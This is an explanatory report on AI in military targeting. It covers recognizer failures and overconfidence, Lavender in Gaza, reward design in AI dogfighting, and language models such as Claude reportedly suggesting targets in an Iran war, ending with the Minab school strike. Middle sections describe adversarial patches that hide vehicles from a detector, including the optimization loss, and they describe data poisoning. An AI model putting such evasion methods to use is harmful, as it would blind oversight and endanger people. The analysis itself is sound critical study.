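Several groups have measured how much worse detectors perform on aerial images of places they weren't trained on. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University attribute the drop to differences in factors such as road networks, vehicle types and lighting. They used image generators to narrow the gap between the old region and the new one, which improved a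 standard accuracy measure by 4% to 23%.

Liezenga and colleagues, who work at European defense companies and research institutes, tested public detectors on new footage of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles in France and Norway. The best reached an average precision of about 30%, on a scale where 100% means finding every object without false alarms. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best result on aerial images from about 19% to 27%, but worsened results on images taken from the ground. None of these detectors had been trained on military footage, so the test is better evidence of how badly skills learned on civilian images carry over than of how well the systems that armies field perform.

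A change in viewing angle can make a trained recognizer much less accurate. Shaya trained networks on radar views of vehicles from certain angles above the horizon and tested them at others. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time when tested at that angle.

Adding the missing training images for only some vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. In one test with a 45-degree gap, Shaya added images from the new angle for 30 of the 40 types. Accuracy on the other ten fell from 22% to 9%, and the network labeled about 90% of their images as one of the 30. It had apparently learned to associate the angle itself with those 30 types. An operator would see a system that recognized most vehicles fairly well at that angle and would get no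 warning that it nearly always misidentified a few types.

### High scores on unfamiliar images

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognizer that had failed in this way. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it first received data from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. He gave approximate figures in a talk and did not explain how the Air Force had measured confidence, so the account is more useful as an example than as a measurement.

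The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose its input is an image of an empty concrete runway with a road measurement of 2, twice the largest value in training. Then z is 3.5 and the score is 0.97, higher than for any launcher in the training images. The score depends on how far an image is from the dividing line where z is 0, and an image unlike all the training data can be very far from it.

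Models that choose among several classes have a further problem. They calculate a separate z for each class and usually convert these into scores with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here k is a class, p_k is its score and K is the number of classes. The scores always add up to 1, so if the only classes are "launcher" and "truck", the model divides the whole score between them even when the image shows a combine harvester.

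In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to satellite and aerial scenes and tested how well the scores of 16 networks matched their accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. No system can recognize much through solid cloud, but the scores should have fallen along with accuracy. Almost every network's scores were too high, and under the heaviest cloud the average gap between score and accuracy ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points. A common correction, which divides every z by a constant chosen on clear images, did not solve the problem.

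Simulated cloud is a crude substitute for real weather, but *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern with undamaged everyday photographs. The models had learned broad classes from some of their subtypes and were then tested on others, much as a recognizer trained on older launchers might have to classify a new one. Accuracy on the new subtypes was between 30% and 70%, while average confidence was between 64% and 90%.

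Scores may still be useful if they are lower for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones, because an analyst could then check the low ones. Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one type of ship out of training and checking whether the model scored it lower than the types it had learned. They did this for three types of ship in each of two sets of radar images. In three of the six tests, even the best of six models did worse than guessing, meaning the unknown ships tended to get higher scores. Measuring how far an image's features lay from those of the training images often worked better, but it was also slightly worse than guessing for tankers in one of the sets.

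Overall accuracy can hide such failures. Awais and colleagues trained one model on a set of mostly cargo ships and tested it on the other set, where it was right 64% of the time. It labeled almost every ship "cargo" and identified no tankers or fishing boats, but about 64% of the ships in that set were cargo ships.

### Images that an enemy has altered

An enemy who knew the two weights could exploit the shortcut by covering the desert road instead of disguising the launcher. Covering most of the road, so that its measurement fell from 1 to 0.2, would lower the score from 0.92 to 0.52, and the software would not report the launcher even though any person could still see it. Disguising the launcher so that it looked no more like a launcher than a truck does would lower the score only to 0.71, and the software would still report it.

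An attacker with access to a real network can find such changes automatically, using nearly the same arithmetic as training. The weights stay fixed, and the procedure adjusts the pixels of a pattern until the score falls. An image altered to mislead a model in this way is called an adversarial input. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns to hide cars from a detector by minimizing this quantity:

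loss(P) = S_max + 0.01 × N(P) + 2.5 × V(P)

P is the pattern, and S_max is the highest score the detector gives to any object in the image. N(P) penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce, and V(P) penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels.

Researchers printed the patterns on paper about 1.2 meters by 0.8 meters, put them on car roofs and filmed the cars from 40 to 60 meters up. The detector's scores fell to between 20% and 34% of their normal level. In simulations, patterns laid on the ground around the car had worked better than roof patterns, lowering scores to as little as 14% of normal. Outdoors they did worse than roof patterns, leaving scores at 43% and 75% of normal in two street tests.

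The attack was easier than a real one would probably be. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an old model called YOLOv3, and the cameras were much closer than a satellite would be. Covering the roof accounted for part of the effect, since even a random pattern considerably reduced the detector's accuracy in the simulations. An enemy without the weights would have to design patterns using another model and hope they also worked on the real one. That may be easier if the army's detector is a public model trained further, because the enemy can download the original.

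Enemies may also tamper with the training images, which is called data poisoning. ARI warns that a model trained on such data could consistently mistake one kind of vehicle for another, and that an operator would have no way to notice at the time. By contrast, a soldier who sees brightly patterned paper on a roof may suspect a trick.

### What interpretability research can recover

Researchers can learn a good deal about a network without reading its weights one at a time. The simplest way is to change part of an image and see how the score changes. Li and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, divided radar images into the vehicle (V), its shadow (S) and the surrounding ground (G). They replaced different combinations of these regions with noise and calculated each region's contribution, called its Shapley value. For the ground, the formula is:

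φ_G = ⅓[v(G) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(G,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Here v is the z that the network assigns to the correct class when only the regions in brackets are intact. Each pair of square brackets holds the change from adding the ground to some combination of the other regions, and φ_G is a weighted average of those changes.

In the eight networks Li and colleagues tested, the ground made up 27% to 50% of the total contribution. It contributed more than the vehicle in the four largest networks, although all eight were right at least 92% of the time. This is better evidence of a shortcut than Shaya's blanked images, because these networks were trained on whole images. The result still depends on what replaces the missing region, since a patch of noise can itself affect the score.

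Li and colleagues also examined which properties of the ground influenced the networks. In the original images, the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type. When they randomized that contrast, the ground's contribution fell, so the networks had probably been using the contrast. The larger networks still relied on the ground, and the researchers suspect that these networks had memorized its texture.

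Heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected the score, show this in finer detail. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical recognizer that cannot classify a fishing boat as military or civilian. A heat map shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score, so the operator can discount the harpoon. But a bright patch over a road would not show whether the network responded to the road's color, its straight edges or the tire tracks on it.

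Other methods examine the activity inside the network. Lehmann and colleagues compared this activity for clear and cloudy versions of the same images. It changed less in networks first trained on satellite or aerial images than in networks first trained on ordinary photographs. The networks first trained on satellite or aerial images also made more than twice as many high-confidence mistakes on images whose internal representation had shifted the most. This may explain why their scores stayed high, but the researchers present it as a correlation and a hypothesis about the cause.

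In a more ambitious approach, researchers try to break the recognizer's internal activity into parts that a person can name. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active for any one image. Someone then looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly and names it, perhaps "paved road". Circuit analysis traces how features in one layer raise or lower the activity of features in the next.

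If switching off the "paved road" feature lowers a recognizer's scores for launchers, its engineers have good evidence of a shortcut, possibly one nobody had thought to look for. However, the autoencoder's features don't capture all of the recognizer's activity, many features have no obvious name, and retraining the autoencoder can produce a different set. Engineers who find no feature for roads therefore cannot conclude that roads don't affect the recognizer's scores.

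## How target priorities are set inside a trained system

A recognizer's score indicates what an object probably is. Whether to attack it, and whether to attack it before something else, also depends on how much its destruction is worth and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. People make these judgments, which more data about the object cannot settle, when they build and adjust the system, whether or not they realize it. They decide what to label as a target, where to set the threshold, how heavily to penalize each kind of error and, in systems that learn by trial and scored outcome, what earns points. The operator rarely sees any of these choices.

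### A ranking with the weight in plain view

Suppose the software ranks targets with a formula that people wrote:

score = p × v − λ × c

Here p is the chance that the target is real, v is its military value on a scale the staff chose, and c is the number of civilians they expect a strike to harm. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points of military value subtracted for each civilian expected to be harmed. Target A is a nearly certain sighting of something minor in open country. Target B is a doubtful sighting of something important near houses.

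| | p | v | c | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Target B | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

B ranks higher when λ is below 0.5, and A ranks higher when it is above. Every column uses the same sensors and estimates, and only the weight on civilian harm differs. An officer who can read the formula can ask who chose 0.2 and object to that value.

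The formula also leaves out part of the harm from mistaken identity. If the target is not real, the strike gains nothing, so the formula counts the mistake only as a wasted bomb. When the target is a person, the mistake also kills someone who should not have been attacked. Adding that person to the expected harm, with a weight of 1 − p, raises c to 1.1 for A and 4.4 for B. At λ = 1, the scores fall to 3.4 and 1.6. Omitting this term is a judgment about mistaken identity, though whoever omits it may not notice.

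### Thresholds, error weights and labels

A threshold involves the same kind of judgment. Let M be the cost of missing a real target and F the cost of nominating a false one. Nominating is better on average if (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which is true when:

p > F / (F + M)

A threshold of 0.9 therefore makes sense if a wrong nomination is nine times as bad as a miss. At 0.6 it is one and a half times as bad, and at 0.5 the two errors are equally bad. Moving a slider from 0.9 to 0.5 is more than a technical adjustment, because it cuts the relative weight on wrong nominations by a factor of nine. These ratios assume that the score is a calibrated probability, which it often is not.

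Engineers can also put the weight into training. The ordinary loss treats both kinds of error alike. Multiplying the part for real targets by a constant, α, makes each miss count α times as much:

L = −[α × y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

This is common practice when real targets are rare in the training data, because otherwise a model can achieve a low loss while finding very few of them. But it changes what the score means. If objects of a certain appearance are real targets with frequency q, the score that minimizes this loss is:

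p = αq / (αq + 1 − q)

When α is 9, an object with a one-in-ten chance of being a real target gets a score of 0.5. An engineer who knows α can convert the score back to the actual probability, but an operator who sees only "0.5" will probably take it for an even chance.

Labels have the earliest effect and are the hardest to correct later. If annotators label fuel trucks as targets along with launchers, training rewards the model for finding fuel trucks. Raising the confidence threshold will not reliably exclude the trucks, since the model may score them as highly as launchers.

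### Learning the weight from past decisions

Instead of writing a formula, an army could record which of two targets its commanders chose and train a model to predict their choices. A common method turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(score_A − score_B))

By this formula, commanders would choose B about 71% of the time if they weigh civilian harm at 0.2, and about 18% of the time if they weigh it at 1. If the model keeps the ranking formula and λ is its only unknown, training recovers λ from the records, and anyone can then read how heavily those commanders weighed civilian harm.

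A neural network would probably not use the formula. It might take in images, intercepted signals and map data and produce a single number for each target. Its rankings imply some trade-off between military value and civilian harm, but nobody chose that trade-off, and no weight in the network corresponds to λ. The trade-off is roughly an average of the ones many commanders made under the rules of the time. If the rules become stricter, the network will keep ranking targets by the old ones until someone retrains it.

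Engineers can still test such a network from outside by raising the estimated number of civilians at target B, keeping everything else about B the same, and seeing when B drops below A. With the written formula and λ at 0.2, B drops below A when the estimate exceeds 8.5 civilians, and an engineer can calculate λ from that threshold. In a network, the switch might come at 8 civilians for one pair of targets and at 30 for another, because training doesn't require the network to weigh civilian harm the same way for every pair.

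The network may also have learned a shortcut, as with the desert road that stood in for the launcher. If the important targets in the records were mostly in crowded buildings, signs of crowding could raise a target's rank. Having more civilians nearby would then make an attack more likely, which is the opposite of what commanders intended.

### Lavender

The most disputed example of these choices comes from the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a program of that name. The officers said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people with similar characteristics.

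A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender, though it doesn't use that name. It lists sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months as examples of incriminating characteristics. In the book's description, people choose the characteristics at first, and the machine later finds others on its own. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which data raise a person's score.

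Human Rights Watch identified positive-unlabeled learning as the likely method, based on a 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI. In this method, the training data label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabeled, because nobody has checked them. The model can estimate the probability that a person with a given profile is on the list of known militants. Dividing that estimate by the share of all militants who are on the list gives the probability that the person is a militant. An estimate of 0.4 becomes 0.8 if the list contains half of all militants, and 0.5 if it contains four-fifths.

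Nobody knows that share exactly, and the correction works only if the listed militants are typical of the rest. They may well have been atypical. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and these were the people it now wanted to find.

The training labels were also in doubt. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. A model trained on such labels can flag a rescue worker without malfunctioning. Other sources said Lavender also flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

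Officers moved the threshold too. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure to produce more. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), Rehak, a computer scientist, says the military lowered the threshold whenever it had hit its initial targets and still had aircraft ready. If so, a person's protection depended partly on how many aircraft were free that day, although spare aircraft do not make a wrong nomination less serious. The interview relies heavily on the same journalism, so it is not independent confirmation.

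According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% of them correct. One of the sources, B., then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man.

The sources also described fixed limits on civilian deaths of 15 or 20 for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. B. recalled that the limit for juniors dropped to five after a week and then rose again. A cap of this kind is cruder than λ because, with a limit of 20, it treats one expected death the same as 19 and allows no military value to justify a 21st. The cap is also much quicker to apply to thousands of targets.

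Militaries can set such caps without AI. +972 Magazine cites an American general who said that in the campaign against the Islamic State, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. The limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

### What Israel denies and what is known

The Israeli military rejected most of this. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it had no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to verify every target independently and that each strike required a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm.

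That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology.

IDF (2024), the military's fuller public account, last updated in October 2026, omits the denial about prediction. It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database". It also says that neither Lavender nor Habsora (the Gospel), a tool that suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine, selects targets by itself or can be the only basis for choosing one. This is compatible with software that rates people, as long as someone properly checks the ratings. The main disagreement is therefore about how much officers checked them.

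Later reporting has supported the account of the civilian-harm limits better than the account of the software. According to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported that mid-ranking officers received authority right after the October 7 attack to order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the military now acknowledges using numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm. The military says the thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

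New claims about Lavender appeared in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary co-directed by Yuval Abraham, who reported the original story. One of its 24 anonymous interviewees said the system had a 15% margin of error and had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel article *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film does not identify most speakers' military roles and makes it hard to tell whether several witnesses support the same claim.

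Lavender's existence and the use of numerical harm thresholds are thus undisputed. Claims about Lavender's error rate, the time officers spent on each name and the number of strikes it led to still rest on anonymous testimony, much of it gathered by one journalist.

### What a 90% accuracy figure means

As with Patriot's alerts, the share of nominations that are correct depends heavily on how rare real targets are. In a population of 100,000 people that includes 1,000 combatants, software that flags 90% of the combatants and 2% of everyone else would make 900 correct nominations and 1,980 wrong ones (2% of 99,000). Only 31% of its nominations would be right, even though it would classify almost 98% of the population correctly.

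Now suppose an officer lowers the threshold to get more targets, and the software flags 95% of the combatants and 5% of everyone else.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Added by lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 900 | 950 | 50 |
| Others flagged | 1,980 | 4,950 | 2,970 |
| Share of nominations that are right | 31% | 16% | under 2% |

The officer gets about twice as many targets, but fewer than one in 50 of the new ones is a combatant.

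The 90% reported for Lavender corresponds to the 31% in this example, not to the 90% detection rate, because the staff checked people whom the software had already flagged. The Lavender figure therefore already reflects how rare militants are. Taken at face value, it means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were wrongly nominated.

An Israeli military intelligence database, described in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, allows a rough estimate of Lavender's false-alarm rate. It lists 47,653 people as active fighters, about 2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. If 33,300 of Lavender's nominations were right, it found about 70% of those fighters and wrongly flagged about one in 600 of the other residents. Very few classifiers of human behavior do that well, but even at that rate Lavender would have wrongly marked thousands of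 people for attack.

There are good reasons to doubt that the real figure was that high. According to +972 Magazine, the checkers looked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than fighting for it. If they used the same loose definition as the training labels, they would have counted it as correct when Lavender flagged a police officer. The check also covered the threshold in use at the time, and the people added by a lower threshold are likely to be the least certain cases. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants handing their phones to a son, a brother or someone else. Such mistakes probably became more common as the war displaced people and they lost or swapped phones.

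### Rewards and air combat

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward in future. The designers define what counts as success but do not label the right actions. The program develops its tactics through training, so they can surprise even people who know how the reward is defined.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested this in its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another using only guns. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. It often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed. Training rules forbid human pilots from practicing such head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. The program also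 had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real fighter has, and if it crashed, it lost only a simulated round.

An invented reward shows how a taste for head-on attacks can come from a single number:

reward = damage dealt − κ × damage taken

Suppose a head-on pass deals 0.6 units of damage on average and takes 0.4, while circling to get behind the opponent deals 0.3 and takes 0.05. If κ (kappa), the weight on damage taken, is 0.5, the head-on pass earns 0.40 and circling earns 0.28, so training favors the head-on pass. If κ is 1, training favors circling, which earns 0.25 to the head-on pass's 0.20. The program trained with κ at 0.5 might look reckless to a pilot because its reward counts damage taken half as much as damage dealt. The reward also has no term for collisions, so training discourages them only where they cause damage.

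The team from Lockheed Martin, which finished second, built a system that could vary its aggression during a fight. Pope and colleagues described the design in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021). They trained several flying programs with different rewards, including an aggressive shooter and a more conservative one, and then trained another network to switch among them. Engineers could read each reward, but the trade-off between attack and caution at any moment depended on the switching network's weights.

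DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI programs had flown a real aircraft, the X-62A (a modified F-16), in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. Unlike the simulated programs, these programs had to respect safety limits and the training rules that human pilots follow. The tests are good evidence that engineers can impose such limits on learned tactics in a real aircraft. DARPA did not publish who won, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the programs fought.

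### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action to explain where people fit in. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what is valuable, and its highest form is setting the "utility function", the goals and limits for a military operation. In the ranking formula, p is a prediction and λ is a judgment.

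Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is economic. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter, because they eat the two together. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and human judgment becomes more valuable because someone has to decide which predictions are worth acting on. But if people can define in advance exactly when to take an action, a machine can apply that one judgment to many cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to be rare in combat, where data are unreliable and goals disputed. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they again argued that greater reliance on AI makes people more important in war.

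Simulated dogfighting falls within the exception because the goal was clear and a simulator could supply as many fights as training needed. People still had to judge how much risk the aircraft should accept. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask who makes the judgments behind an AI system, and when. Here, engineers made the judgment about risk when they wrote the reward, months before the flight, and the pilot who faced the result in the air had no part in it.

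Lavender is a harder test for Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, which lists "targeting error" as the typical danger when goals are well defined but data are sparse. On the reported facts, Israel was in nearly the opposite position. It had surveillance data on most of Gaza's population, but even the officers using the system disagreed about who counted as a Hamas operative. When data are plentiful and judgment is difficult, the scheme calls for people and machines to work together, with people putting a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the software. The officers instead described something close to full automation. If their testimony is accurate, the theory explains the mistake well, but it did not predict that an army would make it on such a scale.

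Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is weak where it infers that judgment will be used more because it has become more valuable. Extra predictions raise the demand for judgment only if the army insists on judging them carefully. An army under pressure to find targets can take the extra predictions and spend less time judging each one, which is roughly what B. described, at 20 seconds a name. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that they were describing what good performance requires, and that an army that skimps on judgment will fight badly and lose legitimacy. They did warn of protracted, controversial wars. But these consequences come late and fall mostly on other people, so they may do little to restrain an officer who needs a list of targets by morning.

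Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, fits Gaza better. It argues that AI depends on stable institutions and orderly data, so militaries are more likely to use it in heavily institutionalized settings, and that this may unintentionally lead to unnoticed human suffering in long, limited conflicts. Gaza was hardly orderly by late 2023, but software could rate its residents because Israel had years of surveillance records on them.

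Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected AI to shift judgment within an army, toward leaders where they can set rules in advance and toward junior staff where they cannot. Both seem to have happened with Lavender. One decision, a general limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, applied to thousands of homes. One of +972 Magazine's sources also recalled adding about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to the system that tracked when targets came home, because attacks had dropped. He said, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

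## Language models that sift intelligence and suggest targets

A language model can combine intelligence reports, transcripts of intercepted calls and the output of other software, then propose or rank targets with a paragraph of reasons for each. By comparison, an image recognizer produces a label and a score, and Lavender reportedly produced a rating from 1 to 100. An officer needs no training to read the language model's output, but the reasons it gives make the system less opaque only if they are the ones that led to its answer.

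### How a language model arrives at a proposal

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every possible next token it calculates a number, z, by the same kind of multiplying and adding that a recognizer uses. It then turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula, to which language models add a setting called temperature, T:

p_k = e^(z_k / T) / (e^(z_1 / T) + e^(z_2 / T) + … + e^(z_K / T))

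Suppose the model has written "The building is" and only two continuations are plausible, "military" with a z of 2 and "civilian" with a z of 1. At a temperature of 1, "military" has a probability of 73% and "civilian" 27%. At 0.5 the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and as T approaches 0 the probability of "military" approaches 100%. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

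The officer sees only the finished sentence, such as "The building is military", which reads the same whether the probability behind it was 73% or 99%. At a temperature of 1, a second run might have produced the opposite. The officer can ask the model for a confidence figure, but that figure is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

A language model has not been trained on last night's intercepts, so search software usually finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. For example, a military's files might hold three documents about a warehouse. A database entry from 2021 lists it as missile storage, a drone report from last week mentions trucks at the gate, and a 2024 memo, held in another system, says that a food importer now rents the building. Given all three, the model may well advise against attacking the warehouse. But if the search misses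 the memo, the model can write a fluent paragraph citing two sources in support of an attack, with no sign that a third exists.

Good software can list the documents it retrieved, which lets an officer check part of the process, but it cannot show how heavily the model weighed each one. Ranking targets also involves a hidden trade-off between military value and civilian harm. A request for "the ten most urgent targets" does not specify this trade-off (λ), so the order depends on one the model learned in training, which nobody in the headquarters chose.

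### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials have said openly that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven had replaced a process in which people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

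Retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, said his staff had built a system that could attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. He said his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran. Cooper has said that AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information and that people make the final decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

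Accounts of what Claude, the language model made by the American company Anthropic, did in the war come from unnamed sources rather than from these statements. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites multiple sources familiar with US operations who said that tools like Claude had sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude was used within Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. By then, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models.

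The figure of 1,000 refers to three different things: the daily capacity that Kurilla described, the approximate number of targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours, and the number of targets that Claude reportedly suggested. No source has shown that Claude picked everything the United States hit that day, although the similar figures could give that impression. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that thousands of analysts had built long target lists before the war. A "suggested" target could be one that Claude found in fresh intelligence, or one that it moved up a list people had compiled years earlier. The reports do not distinguish between these two very different jobs.

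### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents the school's website and years of other traces online.

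On the morning of February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Teachers at the school told pupils that war had started and called parents to collect them. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, collected survivors' accounts. One teacher was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps, and she said a second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that area.

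The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a minute is very little time to move a group of children and make phone calls. Other details are uncertain too. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said the school was hit three times, not twice. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line about 325 meters long that included the school and nearby buildings, so the missiles that hit the school were part of a larger attack on the site.

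The published death tolls differ by almost 20.

| Who gives the figure | When | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | March 2026 | 168 | Reports differ on whether the 168 includes adults |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | March 2026 | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | April 2026 | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars | October 2026 | At least 157 | 123, all 13 or younger |

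The two lower figures are more reliable. The prosecutor announced 156 as a correction of the earlier 168, after DNA tests on remains that nobody could otherwise identify. His government blamed the United States and had no obvious motive to reduce the count. Airwars counts only people it can identify by name and does not rely on the government's list alone. The prosecutor's total includes 73 boys and 47 girls who were students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Many reports nevertheless called it a girls' school. In November, The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) still gave the toll as "up to 168".

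President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack, offering no evidence when he spoke to reporters on March 7, according to ProPublica. Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Trump then suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no US official has provided evidence of this. Within days, the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry pointed to an American missile, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported. In June, Trump said that nobody had done it "on purpose". By then the military had acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

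In March, the Pentagon elevated the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike*). Central Command received the general's findings in April. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay since then to the need to look further into failures that went back years. The White House had promised in March that the Pentagon would release a full report, but the Pentagon had not released one by mid-September.

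Members of Congress have tried several ways to get the report. Some Democrats asked whether AI might have been partly at fault. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he hands over the report, according to Amnesty International USA. Lawmakers repeated the demand in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In November, a resolution to impeach Hegseth cited the strike and the cuts reportedly made before it to the Pentagon office that worked on reducing civilian harm. The House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*.

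The fullest account of the findings comes from officials who described them to Bloomberg in September. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* retells it as a series of failures. American databases still listed the school building as an IRGC facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification remained. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds from the same account that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalize targets, and that cuts had reduced the staff who work on protecting civilians. Two Tomahawks hit the school, and some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the missiles were American.

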